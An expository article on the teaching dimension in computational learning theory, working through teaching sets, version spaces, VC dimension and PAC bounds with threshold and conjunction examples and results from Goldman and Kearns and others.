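# Learning a rule from few labelled examples: the teaching dimension and representative samples

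## Rules, hypothesis classes and consistent learners

The teaching dimension is the number of labelled examples a teacher needs, in the worst case, to eliminate every rule except the correct one from a known set of candidates. It comes from computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies learning mathematically. Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined it under that name in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, and Shinohara and Miyano independently developed much the same framework. Most earlier theory dealt with learners who take whatever examples come along, but Goldman and Kearns had a helpful teacher choose the examples.

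*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the example of a child who looks through a picture book while an adult says which pictures show a dog. Each picture is an *instance*, a thing the learner has to classify. A picture together with the adult's answer is a *labelled example*, positive if the picture shows a dog and negative if it does not. A *rule*, usually called a "concept" in the literature, is a function that gives every instance one of the two labels, including all the pictures the child has not yet seen. The *target* is the rule the child is meant to learn, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the child considers possible. For now, the target always belongs to that class, and teacher and learner agree on what the class contains.

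### Two small classes

Dogs are hard to write down as a function, so the definitions are easier to test on two artificial classes.

In the threshold class, the instances are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every rule has the form "at least t", like a pass mark on an exam. The value of t runs from 1, which makes every number positive, to 101, which makes every number negative, so the class has 101 rules. The target is "at least 60".

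In the conjunction class, an instance is a row of five yes/no features, v1 to v5. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, 01001 is the instance that has only v2 and v5. There are 2^5 = 32 instances. For each feature, a conjunction requires a yes, requires a no, or ignores the feature, which gives 3^5 = 243 rules. A conjunction labels an instance positive if it meets every requirement, and negative otherwise. The rule with no requirements labels all 32 instances positive. Some definitions add a rule that labels everything negative, which is excluded here. The target is "not v1, and v2, and v5", which Goldman and Kearns use as an illustration. It labels 01001, 01011, 01101 and 01111 positive and the other 28 instances negative.

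### Consistency and the version space

A rule is *consistent* with a set of labelled examples if it gives each of them the label it actually carries. The *version space*, in the definition that Mitchell (1997) gives in *Machine Learning*, is the set of all rules in the hypothesis class that are consistent with the examples so far. It can only shrink. Here is what happens to the threshold class when a few examples arrive in no special order:

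| Labelled example | Thresholds still possible | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 to 101 | 101 |
| 80, positive | 1 to 80 | 80 |
| 20, negative | 21 to 80 | 60 |
| 90, positive | 21 to 80 | 60 |
| 50, negative | 51 to 80 | 30 |
| 70, positive | 51 to 70 | 20 |

The number 90 added no information, because every rule that labels 80 positive also labels 90 positive. The rules consistent with all five examples agree on every number up to 50 and from 70 up, and disagree only about the nineteen numbers in between.

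In the conjunction class, positive examples eliminate far more rules than negative ones. If the learner hears that 01001 is positive, then for each of the five features the rule must either ignore it or require the value it has in 01001. Two options per feature leave 32 of the 243 rules. If the learner hears instead that 10110 is negative, this eliminates only the 32 rules that label it positive, so 211 survive.

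Goldman and Kearns's examples for this target begin with 01001, which is positive. Next they give 01111 as positive. It differs from 01001 in v3 and v4, so no consistent rule can have a requirement on either feature, and 8 rules remain: those that require some, all or none of "not v1", "v2" and "v5". Then come three negative examples, each of which breaks exactly one of these requirements. Because 11001 is negative, the rule must include "not v1" (4 left). Because 00001 is negative, it must include "v2" (2 left). Because 01000 is negative, it must include "v5", which leaves only the target.

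A *consistent learner* always outputs a rule from the version space, but it may choose any rule there. Servedio describes a simple consistent learner for conjunctions, the elimination algorithm, which starts with every possible requirement and removes those that a positive example fails to meet. After the examples 01001 and 01111, only "not v1", "v2" and "v5" remain, so the algorithm has reached the target while the version space still holds eight rules. Given the same examples, a consistent learner that prefers the shortest rule would output the rule that labels everything positive. Goldman and Kearns do not let the teacher rely on how a particular learner chooses among consistent rules. Their examples have to bring *any* consistent learner to the target, which means that the version space must shrink to a single rule.

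### What the hypothesis class contributes

It is tempting to credit the examples with all of this. They do very little without the class.

If the rule can be any labelling of the 32 instances, not just a conjunction, there are 2^32 possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Each new labelled instance halves the number that fit, so 2^(32−m) remain after m distinct instances. Goldman and Kearns's five examples leave 2^27, or 134,217,728, of which exactly one is a conjunction.

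Each labelled example halves the number of labellings that still fit, but this doesn't help the learner predict the label of any instance it hasn't seen. For any unseen instance, the remaining labellings come in pairs that differ only on that instance, so half of them label it positive and half negative. Even after 31 labelled instances, two labellings remain, and they differ on the last instance.

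The no-free-lunch theorem turns this into a limit on every learner. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a version in *Understanding Machine Learning* in which the learner sees fewer than half as many random examples as there are instances. For any learning method, there is a target and a distribution of instances for which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner will mislabel at least an eighth of new instances drawn from that distribution. Another learner that assumed the right rule from the start would make no mistakes on the same task. The proof uses the pairing above to show that any guess about an unseen instance is right half the time, averaged over all possible targets.

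So a learner has to rule out most labellings before seeing any examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat the hypothesis class as a statement of prior knowledge. I think this is the right reading, though the "knowledge" may be wrong.

### The VC dimension

How much a class rules out in advance depends on more than the number of rules it has. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. A class *shatters* a set of instances if its rules produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

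The conjunction class shatters the pair 01111 and 10111:

| Rule | 01111 | 10111 |
|---|---|---|
| no requirements | positive | positive |
| v1 | negative | positive |
| v2 | positive | negative |
| v1 and v2 | negative | negative |

The same trick works for all five instances with a single 0. Requiring a yes on the feature that one of them lacks makes that instance negative and leaves the other four unaffected. The rules can therefore produce all 32 labellings of these five instances, so the VC dimension is at least 5.

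Natschläger and Schmitt show in *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials* that the VC dimension is also no more than 5. Suppose the class shattered six instances. Then for each instance, some rule would label it negative and the other five positive, so that rule would contain a requirement that only this instance fails. There would be six such requirements but only five features, so two of them would concern the same feature. If those two were identical, two instances would fail a requirement that only one should fail. If one demanded a yes and the other a no, each of the remaining four instances would fail one of them, though it should meet both. Both cases are impossible, so the class cannot shatter six instances.

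The VC dimension of the class of thresholds is 1. Some thresholds label the number 50 positive and others label it negative, so the class shatters a single number. It can't shatter a pair, because no threshold labels the smaller number positive and the larger one negative, such as 30 positive and 70 negative. Shattering d instances takes at least 2^d different rules, so a small class must have a small VC dimension. A large class can have a small one too, since the VC dimension here would still be 1 with a million thresholds instead of 101.

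Every labelling of a shattered set fits some rule in the class, so the no-free-lunch argument applies in full to that set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that if a class shatters some set of 2m instances, m random examples are not enough to learn it reliably.

### Random examples and the PAC guarantee

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the standard definition of learning "reliably". The learner receives correctly labelled instances, drawn independently at random from a distribution it does not know. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels the next instance from the same distribution. The learner cannot guarantee zero error, because some instances may be so rare that they never appear. It also cannot be certain of a small error, because the draw may be unlucky. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee allows for both by requiring only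 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule has an error of at most ε.

For a finite class H with |H| rules, any consistent learner has this guarantee once the number of random examples m satisfies

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A rule with error above ε is consistent with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them is still in the version space is at most |H| times e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

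With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold class needs 77 random examples. If all hundred numbers are equally likely, the learner then settles on a threshold from 50 to 70 with 95% probability. The conjunction class needs 85 examples, even though there are only 32 instances. This is partly because random draws repeat and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, however lopsided. But the formula is also crude, since it adds up the risk from each bad rule separately, even when the same examples would eliminate many of them together. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David analyse thresholds directly and get ln(2/δ)/ε, which is 37 examples here, no matter how many thresholds the class contains.

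More generally, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that a class has a PAC guarantee of this kind for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of random examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension and doesn't depend on the number of rules in the class.

### A teacher who knows the target

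None of these numbers apply once somebody picks the examples. The threshold class shows how large the difference can be.

To identify "at least 60" exactly, the learner must see both 59 and 60. Without 59, the version space still contains "at least 59", and without 60 it still contains "at least 61". If all hundred numbers are equally likely, it takes 150 random draws on average to see both. A learner who can choose which numbers to have labelled needs at most seven questions to find any of the 101 thresholds, by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. A teacher who already knows the target needs only two examples, 59 labelled negative and 60 labelled positive. These two examples form a teaching set, meaning that they leave only the target in the version space.

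The gap widens as the allowed error ε shrinks. For thresholds on a continuous line, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) puts the number of labels needed on the order of 1/ε for a learner given random examples and log(1/ε) for one that chooses its own questions. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) points out that a teacher needs only two examples however small ε is, a negative one ε/2 below the true threshold and a positive one ε/2 above it.

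The teacher's two examples also give a different kind of assurance from a PAC guarantee, which applies to random draws rather than hand-picked examples and would require far more than two. A learner who sees that 59 is negative and 60 is positive can be certain of the target, with no ε or δ, because the hypothesis class contains only one rule that fits both labels. If the rule might be something other than a threshold, the examples settle the labels of those two numbers and leave the other 98 undetermined.

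## Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled examples with which that rule, and no other rule in the hypothesis class, is consistent. The numbers 59 (negative) and 60 (positive) form a teaching set for "at least 60". All hundred numbers with their correct labels form one too, but 98 of those examples are superfluous, so the useful quantity is the size of the smallest teaching set. This size varies from rule to rule. The *teaching dimension* (TD) of a class C is the size for the rule that needs the most examples:

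TD(C) = max over all rules c in C of min { |S| : S is a teaching set for c }

The definition uses the minimum because the teacher chooses the examples well, and the maximum because the target may be the hardest rule in the class to teach.

In the threshold class, "at least 1" needs only one example, the number 1 labelled positive, because every other threshold labels 1 negative. Likewise, "at least 101" needs only the number 100 labelled negative. Each of the other 99 thresholds, like "at least 60", needs two examples. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with a million thresholds.

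The teacher's choice of examples depends on the target. If the teacher had to choose one list of numbers before knowing the target and could only add the labels afterwards, the list would have to contain all hundred numbers. The rules "at least 37" and "at least 38" differ only on 37, so the list must include 37 to tell them apart, and the same reasoning applies to every other neighbouring pair.

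Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a teaching set a "key", and called a class "teachable by examples" if the size of its keys grows at most polynomially with the length of the instances. Goldman and Kearns presented the teaching dimension at a conference the following year, and thanked the computer scientist Manfred Warmuth for the definition. Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992), in *On Exact Specification by Examples*, introduced the term "specification number" for the size of a single rule's smallest teaching set. The definition of the teaching dimension has hardly changed since. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) credits it both to Shinohara and Miyano and to Goldman and Kearns, and only replaces the maximum with a supremum to cover infinite classes too.

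### Why every consistent learner has to succeed

The teaching dimension counts the examples needed to eliminate every rule in the class except the target. A particular learner may need fewer. For the conjunction "not v1, and v2, and v5", the two positive examples were enough for the elimination algorithm, but a teacher who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses must also give the three negative examples.

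Even a teacher who knows the learner should not be allowed to exploit that knowledge too freely, or the number of examples no longer measures anything about the rules. The two could collude by agreeing beforehand that the number 60 means "at least 60". Shinohara and Miyano studied the case where only one suitable learner has to succeed. They showed that a class can then be taught with a polynomial number of examples exactly when it can be learned from a polynomial number of random ones. In their proof, the teacher encodes the target's serial number in the choice of instances. Goldman and Kearns prevent such codes by requiring every consistent learner to succeed, and they concede that this makes some rules that intuitively seem easy very hard to teach.

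### Five examples for the conjunction, and why four are too few

Goldman and Kearns's five examples are enough for "not v1, and v2, and v5", but a cleverer teacher might conceivably manage with four. Five rivals that are almost the same as the target show that this is impossible:

| Rival | Instances on which it differs from the target |
|---|---|
| target plus "v3" | 01001, 01011 |
| target plus "not v3" | 01101, 01111 |
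| target without "not v1" | 11001, 11011, 11101, 11111 |
| target without "v2" | 00001, 00011, 00101, 00111 |
| target without "v5" | 01000, 01010, 01100, 01110 |

An example eliminates a rival only if the rival and the target label its instance differently. No instance appears in two rows, so each example eliminates at most one of these rivals, and the teacher needs at least five examples.

Goldman and Kearns's set takes one instance from each row, but some other selections also work. The two positive examples must differ on v4 as well as on v3, because otherwise the examples could still allow a requirement on v4. This leaves two possible pairs, 01001 with 01111 and 01011 with 01101. Each of the three negative examples can be any of the four in its row. The target therefore has 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 smallest teaching sets.

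In other classes, the teacher cannot choose between smallest teaching sets because each rule has exactly one. Anthony and colleagues proved this for linearly separable rules, which give each feature a weight and label an instance positive if the weights of its features add up to at least some threshold.

When the teacher can give only a limited number of examples, Kobayashi and Shinohara, in *Complexity of Teaching by a Restricted Number of Examples*, look for the ones that minimize the error of the worst rule a consistent learner might still choose. With four examples for this target, the best choice is to leave out one of the two positive examples. The learner may then add unnecessary requirements on v3 and v4, but will mislabel at most 3 of the 32 instances. If the teacher leaves out a negative example instead, the learner may drop a requirement and mislabel 4.

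A teacher with very little time may have to begin with an example that is not in any smallest teaching set. The rule that requires all five features has only one such set, which consists of 11111, labelled positive, and the five instances with a single 0, labelled negative. If the teacher can give just one example, however, the best choice according to Kobayashi and Shinohara's results is 00000, labelled negative. The worst rule still consistent with that example mislabels 15 instances. After seeing only 11111, the learner could still believe that every instance is positive, and so mislabel 31.

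### From one conjunction to the whole class

The argument for five examples carries over to any conjunction. Let n be the number of features and r the number of requirements in the target. If the target ignores at least one feature, the teacher needs r + 2 examples: two positive examples with opposite values on every ignored feature, and r negative examples that each break a different requirement. If the target has a requirement on every feature, only one instance is positive, so the total is n + 1. Goldman and Kearns combine the two cases as min(r + 2, n + 1).

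Their theorem states this formula as the teaching dimension of the class, which is a little loose, because r belongs to the target. Kobayashi and Shinohara keep the two apart. With five features, the sizes are:

| Requirements (r) | Number of rules | Size of smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |

So the teaching dimension of the conjunction class is 6, one more than the running target needs. In general it is n + 1.

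This value depends on leaving out the rule that labels everything negative. For each of the 32 instances, some conjunction labels only that instance positive. To teach the always-negative rule, the teacher must eliminate all of these conjunctions, which takes all 32 examples. Kobayashi and Shinohara point out that adding the always-negative rule raises the teaching dimension from n + 1 to 2^n.

### Values for other classes

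*Monotone* conjunctions can require a feature to be present but never absent, so one positive example is enough instead of two. The teacher shows an instance that has only the required features, which eliminates every rule that requires anything more. For "v2 and v5" this is 01001. The negative examples 00001 and 01000 then show that both features are required. A rule with r requirements needs r + 1 examples, unless it requires all n features. Then the positive example is unnecessary, because the n instances with a single 0, all labelled negative, already show that every feature is required. Goldman and Kearns's formula is min(r + 1, n), so the class has teaching dimension n.

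Boxes work much like thresholds in several dimensions. The instances are points on a d-dimensional grid, and a rule labels the points inside some box positive. In one dimension, a box is a range, such as 60 to 75. Its smallest teaching set is 60 and 75, labelled positive, and 59 and 76, labelled negative. In d dimensions, the teacher shows two opposite corners as positive, so any consistent box must contain the whole target box. One negative example just outside each of the 2d sides then stops the box from extending further.

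The total for boxes is 2 + 2d examples, and Goldman and Kearns prove that a box with free space on every side needs that many. Only a negative example right next to a side rules out the box that extends one step further on that side, and no single point can do this for two sides. A single positive example would not rule out the box that contains only that point. A box that fills the entire grid has no negative examples, so two opposite corners are enough.

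A *monotone decision list* checks features in a fixed order, and the first one that the instance has decides the label. An example with three features is "if v1, positive; otherwise, if v2, negative; otherwise, if v3, positive; otherwise, negative". The teacher first shows each feature on its own, with 100 labelled positive, 010 negative and 001 positive. This reveals which label goes with each feature but not the order of the checks. The teacher then shows that 110 is positive, so v1 comes before v2, and that 011 is negative, so v2 comes before v3.

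With n features, this method uses n examples for the labels and at most n − 1 for the order. For each feature but the last, the teacher shows an instance that combines it with all the later features with the opposite label. The teacher doesn't need to separate features with the same label, since swapping two neighbours with the same label doesn't change the rule. The teaching dimension is therefore at most 2n − 1. It is also at least n, because each example reveals only the label of the first feature on the list that the instance has. Goldman and Kearns leave the exact value open.

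A teacher can sometimes build a lesson for a complicated rule from lessons for its parts. Suppose the rule is "(v1 and v2) or (v4 and v5)", and the learner knows that it joins at most two monotone conjunctions with "or". To teach "v1 and v2", the teacher gives 11000 as a positive example and 10000 and 01000 as negative examples. The other features are absent from all three, so the second conjunction is false and does not affect the labels. Three similar examples teach "v4 and v5". For k conjunctions with ℓ requirements in total, Goldman and Kearns obtain at most ℓ + k examples, which is 6 here.

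They stress that the learner has to know k. If three conjunctions were possible, "(v1 and v2) or (v4 and v5) or (v1 and v3)" would also fit all six examples. The teacher can force a learner to add conjunctions but cannot limit their number.

Goldman and Kearns's last result applies to any class that is closed under exclusive-or, meaning that for any two rules in the class, the class also contains the rule that labels an instance positive when exactly one of the two does. Suppose an example eliminates a surviving rival g but leaves another rival h. Then the exclusive-or of the target, g and h is also a surviving rival, and the example eliminates it. Each h has a different partner, so every example that eliminates a rival removes at least half of those still surviving. The teacher therefore needs at most ⌊log₂(|C| − 1)⌋ + 1 examples. For the class of all 2^32 labellings of the 32 instances,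 this bound is 32, which is exact because the teacher has to show every instance.

| Class | Teaching dimension | With n = 5 features (or d = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| thresholds | 2 | – |
| monotone conjunctions | n | 5 |
| conjunctions | n + 1 | 6 |
| monotone decision lists | from n to 2n − 1 | 5 to 9 |
| boxes in d dimensions | 2 + 2d | 12 |
| conjunctions and the always-negative rule | 2^n | 32 |
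| all labellings of the 2^n instances | 2^n | 32 |

Small changes to a class can move it from the top of this table to the bottom. *Teaching Classes with High Teaching Dimension Using Few Examples* (Balbach, 2005) notes that the teaching dimension of decision lists becomes exponential in n if they may also check whether a feature is absent. The same holds for two conjunctions joined by "or" if they may require a feature to be absent. In both classes, there are exponentially many rules that each differ from some single rule on just one instance.

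Goldman and Kearns left open whether the teaching dimension of large classes of rules without "not" grows only polynomially. Servedio's *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001) showed that it can grow exponentially, even for formulas of moderate size that use only "and" and "or".

### Finding a smallest teaching set

The proofs for conjunctions and boxes also show how to construct a smallest teaching set. For a class with no such structure, the teacher has to search for one, and Goldman and Kearns show that this search is a well-known problem called *set cover*. Given some objects and a collection of sets, it asks for the fewest sets that together contain all the objects. Here the objects are the target's rivals, and each instance provides the set of rivals it eliminates. A teaching set is a choice of instances whose sets cover all the rivals. For the running conjunction, there are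 242 rivals to cover and 32 sets to choose from.

The *greedy algorithm* always picks the example that eliminates the most surviving rivals. A small case shows how it can go wrong. Suppose the learner knows that the rule is one of seven conjunctions, and the teacher has only four instances available. The target is the rule with no requirements, which labels all four positive. A cross means that the example eliminates the rival:

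| Rival | 01111 | 10111 | 11011 | 11101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | × | | | |
| v1 and v3 | × | | × | |
| v1 and v3 and v4 | × | | × | × |
| v2 | | × | | |
| v2 and v3 | | × | × | |
| v2 and v3 and v4 | | × | × | × |

The greedy algorithm starts with 11011, which eliminates four rivals, more than any other instance. The rules "v1" and "v2" remain, and no single instance eliminates both, so the algorithm adds 01111 and 10111 and ends up with three examples. But 01111 and 10111 eliminate every rival by themselves, so the smallest teaching set has two examples and does not include 11011.

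The greedy algorithm does better on the full conjunction class. If it breaks ties in the right way, it picks Goldman and Kearns's five examples in their original order. These eliminate all 242 rivals, removing 211, 24, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, and no smaller set of examples can eliminate them all.

The greedy algorithm's teaching set is larger than the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. Suppose the smallest teaching set has k examples and the target has m rivals. At any stage, those k examples together would eliminate all the surviving rivals, so at least one of them eliminates at least 1/k of the survivors. The greedy choice eliminates at least as many. After j steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)^j ≤ m·e^(−j/k) rivals survive. This number falls below 1 once j exceeds k ln m, so the algorithm stops after at most k ln m + 1 examples. Shinohara and Miyano give a guarantee of the same form. With k =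 5 and m = 242, the bound is 28 examples, so it can be far too high.

Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, analyse a different greedy procedure, which has no fixed target. It picks the labelled examples that leave the fewest rules, and ends up teaching the rule that remains. Theorists use it to look for the rule in a class that is easiest to teach. If it adds one example at a time, it may need a number of examples proportional to log |C|, even when some rule in the class has a small teaching set.

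### Why the search is hard

No known algorithm finds a smallest set cover quickly in every case. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, including many for which researchers have found none in decades.

Finding a smallest teaching set is as hard as set cover, because any set-cover problem can be written as a teaching problem. Each set becomes an instance, and each object becomes a rival rule that labels positive exactly those instances whose sets contain the object. The target rule labels everything negative. Each example then eliminates exactly the rivals that correspond to objects in its set, so a smallest teaching set gives a smallest cover. Shinohara and Miyano used this kind of translation, starting from a close relative of set cover, to prove that finding a smallest teaching set is NP-hard. Goldman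 and Kearns add that the problem stays hard even if every instance is a positive example of at most three rules.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies a demonstrator by fitting a linear rule that picks an action in each situation. The teacher chooses which situations to demonstrate. Finding the fewest demonstrations is again as hard as set cover, but the greedy algorithm stays within a factor of log(A − 1) of the minimum, where A is the number of possible actions.

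Even the greedy algorithm needs the whole table of rivals and instances. With five features, the table has 242 rows and 32 columns. With thirty, it would have about 2 × 10^14 rows and a billion columns, too many to write out, although the recipe for conjunctions still gives a smallest teaching set at once. Goldman and Kearns therefore asked whether finding a smallest teaching set is also hard for natural classes whose rules have short descriptions. Servedio showed that it is NP-hard for one such class, in which each rule consists of two linearly separable conditions and a positive instance must meet both.

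A rule in an infinite class may have no finite teaching set. In *Undecidability of Learnability*, Caro (2021) considers the class of thresholds on the natural numbers, together with the rule that labels every number negative. Two examples still identify any threshold. But any finite set of negative examples also fits a threshold above the largest number shown, so the always-negative rule has no finite teaching set and the class's teaching dimension is infinite. Caro also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every class that a computer program can describe, whether its teaching dimension is finite.

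## How the teaching dimension compares with other measures of difficulty

Adding the always-negative rule to the thresholds on the natural numbers makes the teaching dimension infinite but leaves the VC dimension at 1. Random examples are therefore enough to learn the class approximately, but the added rule makes the class impossible to teach exactly. Either measure can also be much larger than the other for finite classes.

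### Hard to teach, easy to learn approximately

Goldman and Kearns start with the rule that labels every instance positive. For each instance, they add a rule that labels only that instance negative. With four instances, the class looks like this:

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all positive | + | + | + | + |
| all but a | − | + | + | + |
| all but b | + | − | + | + |
| all but c | + | + | − | + |
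| all but d | + | + | + | − |

Suppose a class contains the rule "all positive" and, for each instance x, the rule "all but x", which labels only x negative. No rule labels two instances negative, so the class cannot shatter a pair and its VC dimension is 1. But to teach "all positive", the teacher has to show every instance, because only the label of x can eliminate "all but x". The teaching dimension is therefore one less than the number of rules, or |C| − 1. No finite class can exceed this bound, because a teacher can always eliminate each other rule with one example.

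On the numbers 1 to 100, this class and the threshold class both have 101 rules and VC dimension 1. The PAC formula for finite classes gives a sample size of 77 random examples for both, but this class has a teaching dimension of 100, compared with 2 for the threshold class.

A helpful teacher needs 100 examples where 77 random ones will do because the teacher has to meet a stricter standard, which is to eliminate every rule except the target. Any two rules in this class disagree on at most two of the hundred numbers, so if all the numbers are equally likely, a learner who has seen no examples can pick any rule and have an error of at most 2%. Goldman and Kearns mention a possible variant in which the examples only have to eliminate rules that are not close to the target. With a tolerance of 2%, the teacher would not need to give any examples for this class.

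### Easy to teach, high VC dimension

For the opposite gap, Goldman and Kearns give each rule one instance that it alone labels positive. They then add a few instances whose labels spell out the rule's number in binary. With four rules, two such digits are enough:

| Rule | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | first digit | second digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| 1 | − | + | − | − | − | + |
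| 2 | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | − | − | − | + | + | + |

Only rule 2 labels x2 positive, so that one example is enough to teach it. Each of the other rules can also be taught with one example, so the teaching dimension is 1. The two digit instances receive all four possible labellings, so the class shatters them and has VC dimension 2. The same construction with 1,024 rules would have VC dimension 10 and teaching dimension 1. The VC dimension cannot exceed the teaching dimension by more than this in a class of that size, because shattering d instances takes at least 2^d rules.

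The VC dimension is high because a random distribution might produce only digit instances, and the learner would then have to see each digit. A teacher avoids this by choosing other instances.

### What the VC dimension still implies

The two measures are somewhat related. Goldman and Kearns prove that a class C with VC dimension d has a teaching dimension of at most d + |C| − 2^d. The teacher first shows the d instances of a shattered set with their labels. Each of the 2^d possible labellings of that set matches at least one rule, and only one labelling is correct, so these examples eliminate at least 2^d − 1 rules. At most |C| − 2^d incorrect rules remain, and the teacher can eliminate each with one more example.

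This bound is exact for "all positive" and its rivals (100) and for the class of all labellings of 32 instances (32), but it is loose for classes between these extremes. It gives 100 for the thresholds, which need 2 examples, and 216 for the conjunctions of five features, even though only 32 instances exist.

A measure that Natarajan proposed gives a bound in the other direction. It is defined for a cautious learner who picks the most specific consistent rule, the one whose positive instances every other consistent rule also labels positive. For "not v1, and v2, and v5", the positive examples 01001 and 01111 are enough, because all eight remaining rules label the target's four positive instances positive. No conjunction needs more than two examples for such a learner, so Natarajan's dimension is 2 for this class, compared with a teaching dimension of 6. Adding the always-negative rule raises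 the teaching dimension to 32 but leaves Natarajan's at 2, since a cautious learner labels everything negative until it sees a positive example.

Any teaching set also works for the cautious learner, so Natarajan's dimension never exceeds the teaching dimension. Natarajan proved that for rules over n yes/no features, the VC dimension is at most n times Natarajan's dimension. Goldman and Kearns conclude that the VC dimension of such rules is also at most n times the teaching dimension.

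The VC dimension alone does not bound the teaching dimension, as the example of "all positive" and its alternatives shows. It does, however, limit the number of examples needed to teach the *easiest* rule in a class.

### One hard rule

On the numbers 1 to 100, removing "all positive" from its class lowers the teaching dimension from 100 to 1. Each of the hundred remaining rules needs only one example, because if 37 is negative, for instance, the rule must be "all but 37". Removing one rule can never lower the VC dimension by more than 1, and here the VC dimension stays the same.

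Goldman and Kearns generalize this. If a class C has a teaching dimension of at least |C| − k, then removing some rule from C reduces the teaching dimension to k or less.

The proof starts with the hardest rule f and one of its smallest teaching sets. Each example in that set eliminates some rule that no other example in the set eliminates, because otherwise the teacher could leave the example out. For any other rule g, the set contains an example on which f and g disagree. The rules that were eliminated by only one of the other examples all agree with f on this instance, so they disagree with g. Showing the instance with g's label therefore eliminates all of them. Since the teaching set was almost as large as the class, at most k − 1 rules other than g are left, and k examples in total are enough to teach g.

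For a class with one very hard rule, Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching a different rule first and then listing the instances on which the target differs from it. For example, a teacher could teach "all positive" by first teaching "all positive except instance 37" and then adding that instance 37 is also positive. This takes two steps instead of a hundred examples, but the learner has to understand the second step as a correction, which an arbitrary consistent learner would not do.

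The theorem is useful only when the teaching dimension is close to the size of the class. For example, the conjunctions of five features and the always-negative rule form a class of 244 rules with a teaching dimension of 32. The theorem guarantees only that removing some rule leaves a teaching dimension of at most 212, but removing the always-negative rule lowers it to 6. A high teaching dimension can therefore come from one rule or from all of them, and which it is cannot be determined from the number alone.

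### The average teaching set

An obvious fix is to average the size of the smallest teaching set over all the rules in the class. For the thresholds, 2 rules need one example each and 99 need two. For "all positive" and its rivals, 1 rule needs 100 examples and 100 rules need one each. Both classes total 200 examples for 101 rules, an average of about 1.98, although their teaching dimensions are 2 and 100.

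Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, cite a proof by Kuhlmann that the average teaching dimension is below a fixed constant for every class with VC dimension 1 on finitely many instances.

Adding the always-negative rule to the conjunctions of five features barely moves the average, from 5.2 examples to 5.3.

#### How large the average can get

Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues showed in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors* that the worst possible average teaching dimension for a class of m rules is on the order of √m. A "witness set" is a teaching set without its labels.

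Their upper bound uses a theorem of the mathematician John Adrian Bondy, which says that some set of k − 1 instances is always enough to tell k rules apart. In a class of m rules, each of the k hardest can therefore be taught starting from the same k − 1 instances. Any rule outside this group agrees with at most one of the k on all these instances, so ruling it out takes at most one extra example for one member of the group. Together, the k hardest rules need at most k(k − 1) + (m − k) examples, which is an average of at most k − 2 + m/k. The easiest of them needs no more than this average, and neither does any rule outside the group. When k is near √m, the limit is about 2√m. In a class of 101 rules, for instance, at most ten rules can need more than 18 examples.

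Kushilevitz and colleagues show that the average can be this large by building classes from finite geometry. A projective plane of order p has p² + p + 1 points and the same number of lines. Each line contains p + 1 points, each point lies on p + 1 lines, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The instances are the points. The class has one rule for each line, which labels the points on that line positive, and one rule for each point, which labels only that point positive.

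A line needs two examples, any two of its points, because no other line contains both. A single point needs p + 2 examples. The teacher has to show that the point is positive and then rule out each of the p + 1 lines through it. Each line needs its own negative example because these lines share no other point. With p = 31, the class has 1,986 rules. Half are single points, which need 33 examples each, and half are lines, which need 2, so the average is 17.5.

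Removing one rule from this class does not help, because 993 rules are equally hard to teach. The class has VC dimension 2, because if a line contains three points, no other line contains exactly two of them. So the average teaching dimension, which is always small when the VC dimension is 1, can grow without limit when the VC dimension is 2.

#### Formulas with "or"

Many classes that people study are much easier to teach. A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) joins conjunctions, called terms, with "or", as in "(v1 and v2) or (v4 and v5)". Suppose the formulas are monotone and the learner knows only that they have at most s terms.

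If the target has exactly s terms, the teacher can teach each term separately and needs at most (n + 1)s examples. If it has fewer, the teacher also has to prove that there isn't another term, which can take a very large number of examples. Suppose there are 200 features and a limit of three terms, and the target has only two terms, one requiring v1 to v100 and the other v101 to v200. An instance that lacks only v1 and v101 is negative. A third term that required the other 198 features would make it positive but change no other label, because adding either missing feature completes one of the existing terms. The teacher therefore has to show this instance to rule out that third term. The same is true for each of the 100 × 100 instances that lack one feature from each term, so the target needs at least 10,000 examples.

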